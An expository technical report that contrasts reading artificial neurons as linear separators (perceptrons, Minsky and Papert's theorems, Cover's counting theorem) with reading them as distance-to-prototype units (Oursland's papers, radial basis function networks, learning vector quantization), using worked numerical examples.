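# Linear-separator and prototype-matching models of the artificial neuron

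## An artificial neuron and the two ways of reading it

An artificial neuron is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. Early designers took the idea from the biological neuron. Artificial neurons are the basic units of an artificial neural network, in which the outputs of some neurons serve as the inputs of others. Training a network means adjusting the weights and constants, over many examples, until the final outputs suit the task.

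People agree about the arithmetic and disagree about what the resulting number means. In one picture the weights mark out a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs, and a larger output means stronger evidence that the input belongs on the far side. In the other picture the neuron holds a stored example, and its output depends on how close the input lies to that example. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, gave the second picture an unusual twist. He argued that ordinary neurons already compute something close to a distance, so that a small output marks a good match. (Mahalanobis distance is distance from a mean, counted in standard deviations along the data's own axes of variation.)

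The question matters most in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from the numbers inside it. A researcher who sees a neuron output 45 on one sentence and 0 on the next has to decide which sentence contains the thing the neuron detects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, defines two measures that depend on the answer. Specificity is the likelihood that a concept is present, given that its detector fires. Sensitivity is the likelihood that the detector fires, given that the concept is present. To estimate sensitivity, the team had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out the relevant snippets of text from 160,000 for each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge turned up too rarely to use. For the other three concepts, the team counted a detection whenever the matching feature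 was active in the snippet, and found that the features did not fit their labels perfectly.

Those features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Training pushes most of an SAE's features to zero on any given input, so a positive value is the natural event to count. For an ordinary neuron, a positive value may not be the right event to count, because its small outputs could be the ones that indicate a match.

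### The parts of a neuron

The inputs form a vector, x = (x₁, x₂, …), which is an ordered list of numbers. A vector is also a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of graph paper, three fix a point in a room, and the 784 pixel values of a small image fix a point in 784-dimensional space. Nobody can picture 784 dimensions, but the algebra is the same as in two.

The neuron has a weight vector w, with one weight for each input, and a bias b, which is a single number. Adding the bias to the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … gives the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output, the activation. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes how the usual choice of activation function has changed. A thresholding unit outputs 0 below some value and 1 above it. When researchers turned to training methods that need smooth functions, they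 adopted the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. In hidden layers, the ones between a network's input and its output, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) has since mostly replaced the sigmoid. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. The university course page *Neural Networks* works through a layer of three neurons whose input is four standardized measurements of a flower, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0, 1.5). One neuron has weights (1, 0.5, 0, 1) and bias 0.1, so its pre-activation is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. The other two have pre-activations of −0.75 and 2.05. After ReLU, the layer's activations are 1.6, 0 and 2.05, which form the next layer's input vector.

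Authors' terms vary. Duch and Jankowski (2001), in *Transfer functions*, use "activation" for the weighted sum before any further function is applied to it. In this report, that sum is always called the "pre-activation".

The inputs for which z is zero form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. With two inputs it is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces, one where z is positive and one where it is negative. For a ReLU neuron, the positive side is the active region, the set of inputs that produce an activation above zero. The weight vector is perpendicular to the hyperplane and so sets its tilt, while the bias shifts its position. The course notes *Cs231n Linear Classification* point out that without a bias, every such line would pass through the origin, because an input of all zeros would always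 score zero.

The second picture uses prototypes and Euclidean distance. A prototype is a point in input space that represents what a neuron or a class responds to, such as the average of a cluster of similar inputs. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, which Pythagoras's theorem gives in any number of dimensions: ‖x − c‖ = √((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + …). The double bars denote the length of a vector.

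### One linear neuron and one distance neuron

A linear neuron is one whose output depends on the input only through z = w·x + b, whatever activation function follows. A ReLU neuron is linear in this sense, even though ReLU itself is a nonlinear function. A distance neuron is one whose output depends on the distance between the input and a stored point. Both kinds are old. Duch and Jankowski listed the dot product, the distance to a prototype vector, and mixtures of the two among the main ways for a neuron to combine its inputs. They also noted a similar division among statistical classification methods: some divide the input space with hyperplanes or other surfaces, and others form clusters by measuring similarity.

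A linear neuron with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has as its hyperplane the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. A distance neuron whose stored point, or centre, is c = (3, 4) has the output exp(−‖x − c‖²/2). Here exp(−t) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −t, which equals 1 when t is zero and shrinks quickly towards 0 as t grows. Both neurons contain the numbers 3 and 4, as weights in the linear neuron and as a location in the distance neuron.

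| Input | Linear neuron, z | Distance from (3, 4) | Distance neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 18 + 32 − 5 = 45 | 5 | about 0.000004 |
| (−1, 7) | −3 + 28 − 5 = 20 | 5 | about 0.000004 |

All three values of z are positive, so ReLU would leave them unchanged.

Moving the input from (3, 4) to (6, 8) takes it five units directly away from the line and raises the pre-activation z from 20 to 45. Moving it from (3, 4) to (−1, 7) also covers five units, but parallel to the line. This step is (−4, 3), and its dot product with the weights is 3·(−4) + 4·3 = 0, so z stays at 20. After a hundred such steps, the input is at (−397, 304) and z is still 20. But z grows without limit as the input moves directly away from the line, reaching 2,495 at (300, 400).

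The distance neuron's output is highest at (3, 4) and falls off equally in every direction, so inputs that share an output lie on a circle around that point. It gives (6, 8) and (−1, 7) the same value because they lie on the same circle, although the linear neuron's outputs for them differ by 25.

Linear and prototype-matching neurons both measure distance. For a linear neuron, dividing z by the length of the weight vector, here 5, gives the distance from the input to the line: 4 units for (3, 4) and (−1, 7), and 9 units for (6, 8). *Geometric Approaches to Increase the Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on reconstructing magnetic resonance images, similarly describes the outputs of ReLU layers as coordinates made of relative distances to several hyperplanes. Knowing that an input is four units from a line narrows down its position much less than knowing it is four units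 from a point, because the line extends forever.

### Peaks, templates and zeros

Talk of neurons as "matching a prototype" tends to run together several claims that the example pulls apart.

One implication of prototype matching is that the output peaks at a stored point. The distance neuron's output does this, reaching its maximum of 1 only at (3, 4), but the linear neuron has no largest pre-activation. This difference affects activation maximization, a technique that searches for the input with the highest possible output. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) calls the result of such a search a prototype and adds that, without further restrictions, these prototypes tend to look unnatural. The search would stop at (3, 4) on the distance neuron. On the linear neuron it would continue indefinitely in the direction of the weights, so any result would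 depend partly on the limits the researcher set.

The template reading treats the weight vector as the pattern to be detected and w·x as the score for how well the input matches it. *Cs231n Linear Classification* applies this reading to image classifiers, where each class has its own row of weights as a template and the classifier compares the image with each template by a dot product. It also notes that a template is sometimes called a prototype, which is where much of the confusion starts. In the example, before the bias is added, the template (3, 4) scores 25 against itself, the input (6, 8) scores 50, and (−1, 7), which points in a noticeably different direction, also scores 25. The template scores highest among inputs of its own length, but the neuron does not restrict inputs to one length, so the template need not be the best-scoring input overall.

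In the distance reading, an activation near zero means that the input is close to a prototype. Oursland's version applies this to linear neurons, most directly to those whose activation function is the absolute value, |z|. In the example, |z| is zero everywhere on the line, including at (3, −1) and (−1, 2). The prototype must be one of the points on the line, but the output alone doesn't determine which. The input (3, 4), which is the pattern sought in the template reading, is a poor match in the distance reading, with a value of 20, and (6, 8) is a worse one.

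The distance reading is wrong for the neuron in the table, even though it is a distance neuron. The exponential turns small distances into large outputs, so the neuron outputs 1 at its centre and almost nothing elsewhere. The plain distance, with values 0, 5 and 5, would fit the distance reading. Oursland notes more generally that exponential functions of this kind convert a distance measure into an intensity measure.

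The intensity reading is the more familiar one. It takes a larger activation to mean that a feature is more strongly present, so (6, 8) has more of whatever the linear neuron detects than (3, 4) has, and (−1, 7) has exactly as much as (3, 4). Anthropic's account of how networks represent features includes a version of this idea called "Intensity as Scaling", in which scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. The intensity reading is compatible with the template reading, since one interprets the size of the output and the other interprets the weights. It is incompatible with the distance reading of the same output, because 45 cannot mean both "strongly present" and "far from a match".

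### How the dispute was framed

In the introduction to his October 2024 paper, Oursland cites Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) for the view of neurons as linear separators, and adds in the same sentence that larger activations suggest stronger contributions. He contrasts this with clustering methods, in which a smaller value means firmer membership of a group. A neuron can be a linear separator without its activation indicating strength. A separator uses only the sign of z, so a thresholding unit with the example's weights would output 1 at both (3, 4) and (6, 8). Reading activation as strength requires an output that varies by degree.

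A month later, Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, traced the intensity reading further back, to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model neuron of 1943 and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. As he writes it, the 1943 unit is either true or false, so it also supports the boundary picture better than the intensity reading. Oursland concedes that he cannot disprove the intensity reading, because researchers have never agreed on what an intensity feature is. That complaint is fair, but the distance reading is also hard to disprove. Oursland suggests that an apparent intensity detector for one digit might really measure how far an input lies from all the other digits. If every large output can count as a distance from something else, no large output can be evidence against the theory.

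In a classifier's final layer, the designer settles what a large output means. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) lists the places where deep learning assumes intensity, including the labels, which mark the correct class with a 1 and the rest with 0, and the standard training objective, which rewards a larger output for the correct class. Hidden layers are more open to interpretation, because the next layer can give any activation a negative weight and so reverse its direction. Oursland's first paper acknowledges that this obscures which kind of measure an internal neuron has learned. Oursland's later *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) states outright that the computation is the same on either reading and only the meaning assigned to it differs.

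Evidence can still help decide between the readings, because they suggest different places for the hyperplane. A hyperplane that separates two groups should run through the gap between them, while one that marks a prototype should run through the middle of a group, as it would if the example neuron's usual inputs clustered around (3, −1). With the absolute value as the activation function, one could look for this difference in a trained network. The difference is harder to see with ReLU, because Oursland moves the hyperplane to just outside the cluster, which is also a natural place for a separator.

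## The neuron as a linear separator

The model of a neuron as a linear separator began with neurons that had only two outputs, on and off, and its best-known theorems concern yes-or-no decisions. The idea that a larger output means stronger evidence requires a separate argument from statistics.

### All-or-none neurons and the perceptron

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled the biological neuron as a switch. Their model neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "or" if one active input is enough to fire it, and "and" if it takes both. Because the output has only two values, McCulloch and Pitts treated each firing as asserting the proposition that the stimulus which triggers the neuron has occurred. They showed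 how to build networks that compute any logical combination of the inputs that is false when every input is off.

Although a veto is not a weighted sum, McCulloch and Pitts also proved that networks with vetoes are equivalent, apart from timing, to networks with a milder form of inhibition. Each active inhibitory connection in the milder form raises the firing threshold by one, which has the same effect as subtracting one from the sum of the inputs. The neuron then computes z = w·x + b, with whole-number weights and a bias equal to minus the threshold, and fires when z is above zero.

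The connections in this model never change. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a machine that learns by changing its connections, and he introduced it by contrasting two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed and recognizes a new stimulus by comparing it with them. In the second, which Rosenblatt preferred, experience creates new connections through which a familiar stimulus activates the right response without a separate comparison, and the brain may never record images at all.

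Rosenblatt's perceptron has a retina of sensory points, a set of association units with random connections to those points, and response units. An association unit fires if its total excitatory input minus its total inhibitory input reaches a fixed threshold. In the simplest version, an association unit's output becomes more effective each time it is active, and the response with the strongest total input suppresses the others. Training does not store an image to compare with later stimuli. Similarity still matters, because stimuli that cover much of the same area of the retina tend to activate the same association units.

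This contrast concerns how a whole system stores memories, so it does not determine what one neuron's output means. Rosenblatt's units were all-or-none. He mentioned association units whose response would vary continuously with their input, but did not analyze them.

### What a perceptron can decide

By the mid-1960s, researchers knew that perceptron training would find suitable weights whenever they existed. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, asked when such weights exist. The paper already contains many of the theorems in their 1969 book.

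They treated a picture as a grid of squares, each black or white. A partial predicate, φ, is a yes-or-no test on some of the squares, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perceptron in their sense multiplies the result of each test by a weight α, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

ψ = 1 if α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise.

If the tests were unrestricted, a single test could compute the whole predicate. Minsky and Papert therefore considered how many squares a test must examine. The order of a predicate ψ is the smallest number k for which some perceptron computes ψ using tests that each depend on at most k squares. A predicate of order 1 needs only tests that depend on single squares, so a single thresholding neuron can compute it from the raw pixels.

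Some properties of whole pictures, such as convexity, have a low order. A figure is convex if it contains the midpoint of every pair of its points. A perceptron can run one test for each pair of squares, which gives 1 if both squares are black and the square midway between them is white, and 0 otherwise. It accepts the figure if the total is below 1. Each test depends on three squares, so convexity has an order of at most 3.

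### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Suppose a thresholding neuron computed it, so that z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b was positive exactly when the inputs differed. Each of the four possible inputs would then impose a condition on the weights and bias.

| Input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
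| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the conditions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such neuron exists. Minsky and Papert wrote out the corresponding inequalities for the opposite function, which is true when the inputs are equal.

When plotted, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the two that should produce a yes are diagonally opposite. No straight line can separate those two from the other two, because the diagonals cross.

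The proof assumes that the answer is yes on one side of the hyperplane and no on the other. It covers ReLU, which is zero on one whole side, but not every linear neuron. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −1, no bias, and the absolute value as its activation function computes exclusive-or, because its output |x₁ − x₂| is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Some distance neurons can compute it too. A perceptron can also compute it if one of its tests depends on both inputs. The total x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is then 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so exclusive-or has order 2.

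### Parity and connectedness

Exclusive-or is the smallest nontrivial case of parity, the question of whether the number of black squares is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on a grid of n squares has order n, so at least one test must depend on every square.

The proof uses the group-invariance theorem. Parity depends only on how many squares are black, so rearranging the squares never changes the answer. A perceptron that computes parity will therefore still do so after any reshuffling of the squares its tests look at. Every reshuffled copy's total is above the threshold when the answer is yes, and none is when the answer is no, so the same is true of the average of all the copies' totals. A perceptron that uses this average makes the same decisions as the original, but it gives equal weight to all tests that a reshuffling can turn into one another. The theorem applies whenever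 the rearrangements leave both the predicate and the set of available tests unchanged.

For parity, we need only consider tests that pass when all the squares in a chosen set are black, since any other test is a weighted sum of these. After averaging, a test's weight depends only on the size of its set. In a picture with m black squares, the number of tests of size j that pass is the number of ways to choose j squares from m, which is a polynomial of degree j in m. The perceptron's total is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k, where k is the largest number of squares that any test uses.

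This polynomial must be at or below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, at or below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that alternates this way n times has a degree of at least n, so k must be at least n. With two inputs and tests of single squares, this is another form of the exclusive-or proof, because the total is a straight line in m and cannot rise above the threshold and come back down.

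The weights also become very large. For three squares, parity needs weights such as 1 on each square, −2 on each pair and 4 on the triple. Minsky and Papert showed that such tests cannot avoid this doubling if the totals for odd and even pictures must differ by at least 2. On 20 squares, the largest weight must then exceed a million.

Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough to recognize connectedness, the property of forming a single piece, on grids of every size. They considered pictures in which every other row is black. Such a picture is connected only if each row in between contains at least one black square. Rearranging the squares within an in-between row does not change the answer, so averaging again turns the total into a polynomial, this time in the numbers of black squares in the in-between rows. Minsky and Papert then wrote all these numbers in terms of one variable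 and obtained another polynomial, which has to change sign more times as the number of rows grows.

Three in-between rows of four squares each show how the averaging limits a perceptron. The picture is connected if the rows contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, but falls into two pieces if they contain 3, 3 and 0. Both arrangements have six black squares, six pairs of black squares within a row and nine pairs across rows. After averaging, an order-2 perceptron's total depends only on these three counts, so the perceptron gives both pictures the same answer.

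### How many labelled points a hyperplane can separate

There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square yes or no, and a straight line can separate the yes corners from the no corners in all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) used a theorem from classical geometry to work out how the number of separable labelings grows with the number of points and dimensions.

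Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count for hyperplanes by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some hyperplane can produce. If such a hyperplane can also pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one of its adjustable numbers, so the labellings that double are as many as a hyperplane with one fewer adjustable number could produce. Repeating this step gives

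C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + C(p−1 choose 1) + … + C(p−1 choose N−1)],

where p is the number of points, N is the number of weights plus one for the bias, and each term in the brackets is the number of ways to choose that many things from p − 1. The formula assumes points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. A line in the plane has N = 3, so four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

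A neuron with 784 inputs has N = 785 adjustable numbers and can produce every labelling of up to 785 points. For twice as many points, 1,570, it can produce exactly half of the possible labellings. Cover called this limit of two points per adjustable number the natural separating capacity. The share drops quickly beyond this limit and is below one in a thousand at 1,700 points.

Finding a hyperplane that separates 500 labelled examples in a network's 784-dimensional activation space is no evidence that the network represents anything corresponding to the labels. If the points are in general position, a hyperplane could separate them even if the labels were random.

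### Weights as evidence

None of this explains why a total far above the threshold should mean more than one just above it. Minsky and Papert (1968) gave one explanation in *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of the 1969 book, by deriving a linear threshold rule from probability theory.

Suppose that an input belongs to class A or class B, and that xᵢ is 1 if clue i is present and 0 if it is absent. Clue i is present in a fraction pᵢ of class A and a fraction rᵢ of class B. The odds of A given the clues are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing these clues in class A divided by the probability of seeing them in class B. If the clues are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each clue. The factor is pᵢ/rᵢ if clue i is present and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − rᵢ) if it is absent.

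Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Collecting the terms that contain xᵢ then gives the log-odds in the form z = w·x + b, where

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) − ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − rᵢ)),

and b is the logarithm of the prior odds plus the sum of all the terms ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − rᵢ)). Choosing A whenever z is positive gives the fewest errors.

If a clue is present in 80% of class A and 20% of class B, its presence should add ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds, and its absence should subtract the same amount. A weight has no effect when its input is 0, so the bias includes the −ln 4 for absence. The weight is then the difference between presence and absence, which is 2 ln 4 = ln 16, about 2.77. With three such clues and equally common classes, the bias is −3 ln 4.

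| Clues present | z | Odds in favour of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.16 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| 1 | −1.39 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.16 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Here a larger z does mean stronger evidence, and the scale is exact because each further clue multiplies the odds by 16. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns z into the probability in the last column. It also turns z into a probability for certain pairs of bell-shaped classes. ReLU would keep the differences among positive values but turn both negative values into zero, so strong evidence against A would look the same as weak evidence.

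This gives the intensity reading a statistical basis, but the intensity is that of support for a conclusion. An input with three clues is more likely to belong to class A than an input with two, but it does not necessarily contain more of anything that defines the class.

The argument also depends heavily on the clues being independent, which Minsky and Papert called "a most stringent condition". They expected this to hold where each clue varies because of its own measurement noise, but not where the clues vary because members of a class differ, since one clue then helps to predict the rest.

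Suppose three inputs are copies of the same 80/20 clue. When the clue is present, z is 4.16 and the neuron outputs a 98.5% probability of A. The decision is still correct, but the true probability is only 80%.

Minsky and Papert gave an example in which the decision fails as well. One clue is the result of a coin toss. The other matches it if the input belongs to class A and differs from it if the input belongs to class B. Each clue is present half the time in both classes, so the rule gives it a weight of zero. Yet the two clues together identify the class with certainty, because their exclusive-or is true only for class B.

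Even when the clues are independent, training may produce different weights from those given by the statistical rule. Minsky and Papert noted that perceptron training is sensitive mainly to the outer edges of the classes, while the statistical rule takes all inputs into account equally. Two neurons can therefore classify every training example the same way and still have very different values of z.

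### Distance from the hyperplane

Dividing z by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the hyperplane, as in the earlier example, and this requires no assumptions about probability. To see why, let x₀ be the point on the hyperplane nearest to an input x. The shortest path from x₀ to x runs parallel to the weight vector, so x = x₀ + d·w/‖w‖, where d is the distance, with a minus sign on the side where z is negative. Substituting this into the formula for z gives

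z = (w·x₀ + b) + d(w·w)/‖w‖ = d‖w‖,

because w·x₀ + b is zero on the hyperplane and w·w is ‖w‖². The signed distance is therefore d = z/‖w‖. For the neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, the origin has z = −5, which puts it one unit from the line on the negative side.

Multiplying the weights and the bias by 10 multiplies z by 10 but leaves every distance from the hyperplane unchanged. The length of the weight vector is therefore an arbitrary scale for measuring distance, but it matters a great deal for weighing evidence. Suppose the three clues had been less reliable, each present in 60% of class A and 40% of class B. The weights would be 2 ln 1.5, about 0.81, instead of 2.77, and the bias would shrink in the same proportion. The hyperplane would not move, so an input with all three clues would be the same distance from it. But the odds in favour of A for that input would be about 3.4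 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. An interpreter who divides z by ‖w‖ to compare two neurons removes this difference.

### Bent boundaries in deeper layers

A neuron in a later layer has a boundary that is a hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's activations. The same boundary usually bends in the space of the network's original inputs.

Suppose a first layer has two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), which feed a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation z = h₁ + h₂ − 1. The second-layer neuron's boundary, z = 0, is the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1 on a graph of h₁ and h₂. On a graph of x₁ and x₂, the boundary has three straight parts: the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where both inputs are positive, the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative and h₂ is therefore zero, and the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative and h₁ is therefore zero. The boundary bends where it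 crosses a first-layer hyperplane, because a ReLU switches on or off there. Additional neurons and layers create more places where it can bend.

A point's signed distance from the boundary can differ between one layer's space and another's. The input (3, −4) gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and z = 2. It is 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the boundary in the later neuron's space, but 2 units from it in the original space. The nearest boundary point in the later neuron's space is (2, −1), which no input can produce because a ReLU activation is never negative.

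The bending depends on the nonlinear step between layers. Minsky and Papert discussed two-layer machines, built by A. Gamba, in which the tests are themselves thresholding neurons. These machines can compute parity with about one inner neuron per square. For two inputs, one inner neuron fires if x₁ + x₂ is above 0 and another fires if it is above 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives exclusive-or. Without the inner thresholds, the machine would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum, so it would be back to order 1. Minsky and Papert admitted that they did not understand multi-layer machines well, but they conjectured that recognizing connectedness would still take an impractical number of inner neurons.

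Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had taken the 1969 book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, although the serious limitations it demonstrated were those of one-layer perceptrons. By then researchers had trained a multilayer network to compute exclusive-or in 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert thought this number should be explained too, and wanted a theory of which tasks such a network would learn quickly or slowly.

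### Decisions and degrees

The limits that Minsky and Papert proved apply to a perceptron's yes-or-no decisions, regardless of what the size of its total might mean. Their averaging argument relies on this because it replaces one perceptron with another whose totals may be quite different. The replacement is valid because both totals always fall on the same side of the threshold, so the two perceptrons make the same decisions.

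One recognizer in Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper, designed to accept a single figure in a single position, has its smallest total for the best match. It divides the picture into regions and tests each one, giving 0 if the region matches the figure exactly and 1 if it does not. The total is the number of mismatched regions, and the recognizer accepts the picture only if this is below 1. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the threshold gives a perceptron that makes the same decisions but has its largest total for the best match. A linear separator can therefore have either its largest or its smallest total for the best match.

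In their chapter on probabilities, Minsky and Papert interpret the size of the weighted sum as the weight of evidence from independent clues. They also call choosing the nearest class average and choosing the largest weighted sum "essentially the same", so they do not present boundaries and prototypes as rivals. But the sum represents this evidence only before the threshold is applied, and the perceptron still outputs only yes or no. The networks that Papert described in 1988 had units that passed on a level of activation, and the theorems about perceptrons do not establish what such a level means.

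## Neurons that measure distance to a prototype

A distance neuron's output has a known relation to a stored point because the designer fixes that relation before training. The best-known networks of such neurons are radial basis function (RBF) networks, which date from the late 1980s. "Radial" means that the output depends on the input's distance from the stored point but not its direction.

### The radial basis function network

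Mathematicians were already using radial functions to fit smooth surfaces through scattered data points. In *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, Broomhead and Lowe (1988) turned this method into a neural network. They treated learning as fitting a surface to the training examples. The network's output for a new input is the height of the fitted surface at that point.

Building and running such a network takes four steps.

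1. The designer chooses centres c₁, …, cₘ in the input space, for example a selection of the training inputs.
2. Each hidden neuron computes the distance from the input to its own centre, rⱼ = ‖x − cⱼ‖.
3. The neuron passes this distance through a fixed function φ. The usual choice is a Gaussian, exp(−γr²), as in the first section's distance neuron, where γ was ½. A larger γ makes a narrower bump.
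4. An output neuron combines the results linearly: s(x) = λ₀ + λ₁φ(r₁) + … + λₘφ(rₘ).

The output neuron is a linear neuron with weights λ₁, …, λₘ and bias λ₀, so an RBF network contains both kinds of neuron.

Once the designer has fixed the centres and φ, only the λs remain to be learned, which is a linear algebra problem. With one centre per training example and no bias, an exact fit requires solving as many equations as there are unknown weights. A theorem by Charles Micchelli guarantees a unique solution for a large class of functions φ, provided that no two data points coincide. Multilayer networks of sigmoid neurons had no such guarantee, and the step-by-step search used to train them could stop at a poor solution.

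An exact fit reproduces any noise in the data, so Broomhead and Lowe also allowed fewer centres than data points. Finding the weights that minimize the total squared error is then still a linear problem.

The function φ need not be a Gaussian. Broomhead and Lowe also used the multiquadric, √(k² + r²), which is smallest at the centre and grows without limit as the distance r increases. In *Radial Basis Function Networks*, Lowe (2015) called it a mistake to assume that φ must be local and Gaussian, and added that a Gaussian can be a bad choice numerically. A multiquadric neuron can be interpreted as measuring distance, unlike a Gaussian neuron, whose output falls as distance increases.

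### Exclusive-or with two centres

Two Gaussian neurons, exp(−‖x − c‖²), with centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1) make exclusive-or easy.

| Input | Neuron centred at (0, 0) | Neuron centred at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| (1, 1) | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 |
| (1, 0) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| (0, 1) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

An output neuron that fires whenever the sum is below 0.94 computes exclusive-or. It is a thresholding neuron with a bias of 0.94 and two weights of −1, so a match with either prototype counts against firing.

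The Gaussian's curve is essential here, because with squared distances instead, all four sums would be 2. For any centre, the squared distances to two opposite corners of a square add up to the same total as the squared distances to the other two. Broomhead and Lowe likewise found that a network of squared Euclidean distances fails on exclusive-or, as a linear perceptron does.

They used the same two centres to study a harder version of the task, in which the output itself must be 0 or 1. Their formula for a network without an output bias gives each neuron a weight of 0.40 when applied to the Gaussians in the table. The outputs are then 0.46 for equal inputs and 0.30 for different ones, although different inputs should give the higher output. With an output bias of 2.84 and weights of −2.50, the fit is exact. But far from both centres the Gaussians approach 0, so the output approaches 2.84,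 nearly three times the value that stands for "true".

### Choosing and moving the centres

A network with one centre for every training example needs a great deal of computation when the data set is large. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, used far fewer centres and positioned them with a version of k-means clustering, which assigns each input to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned inputs, and repeats. This step needs no labels. As Nowlan pointed out, each centre then depends on many training examples, which reduces sampling error, and the network covers only the part of the input space where data occur.

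A heuristic sets the widths of the Gaussians from the distances between neighbouring centres, and only the output weights need labelled examples. Moody and Darken had considered training the whole network on labelled examples but abandoned this as too slow. Their network learned faster than networks trained by backpropagation, partly because only a few of its neurons respond to any given input. Backpropagation, the standard method for training multilayer networks, works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error depends on each weight.

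Poggio and Girosi (1989) gave a justification for the design in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. Many surfaces pass close to a given set of points, so a learner needs a reason to prefer one. If it minimizes the squared error plus a penalty for roughness, the best surface is a weighted sum of identical functions, one centred on each data point. For suitable penalties, these functions are radial. They also proposed using fewer centres and moving them during training to reduce the error. They described the result as a network that synthesizes prototypes and combines them optimally.

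Wettschereck and Dietterich, in *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations*, measured how much moving the centres helps. They trained networks to pronounce English on 1,000 words and tested them on 1,000 others. The networks received a window of seven letters and had to give the sound and stress of the middle one.

| Network | Letters correct | Whole words correct |
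|---|---|---|
| RBF, centres from k-means | 57.0% | 3.7% |
| Sigmoid neurons, backpropagation | 70.6% | 13.6% |
| RBF, centres moved to reduce the error | 73.8% | 19.8% |

The first RBF network was only slightly more accurate than looking up the most similar training example, which got 53.1% of letters right. Moving the centres made the RBF network more accurate than the sigmoid network, but training it then took about as long as backpropagation.

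Training the centres also changed what they represent. A k-means centre is an average of real inputs, so it is a prototype in the ordinary sense. Wettschereck and Dietterich found that their trained centres differed mainly in the coordinates for the middle letter and had similar values for the surrounding letters. A coordinate with the same value in every centre adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it does not affect which centre is closest. Training had thus positioned the centres to reduce the influence of less important inputs, and they did not represent typical stretches of text.

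Learning vector quantization (LVQ), devised by Teuvo Kohonen, uses prototypes without Gaussians. Each prototype carries a class label, and an input takes the label of the nearest prototype. In the basic version, each training example moves only the nearest prototype, towards the example if their labels match and away from it otherwise. In *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers*, Lee and Lippmann compared LVQ with seven other classifiers, including two versions of backpropagation, on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. The error rates were statistically equivalent on almost all the tasks.

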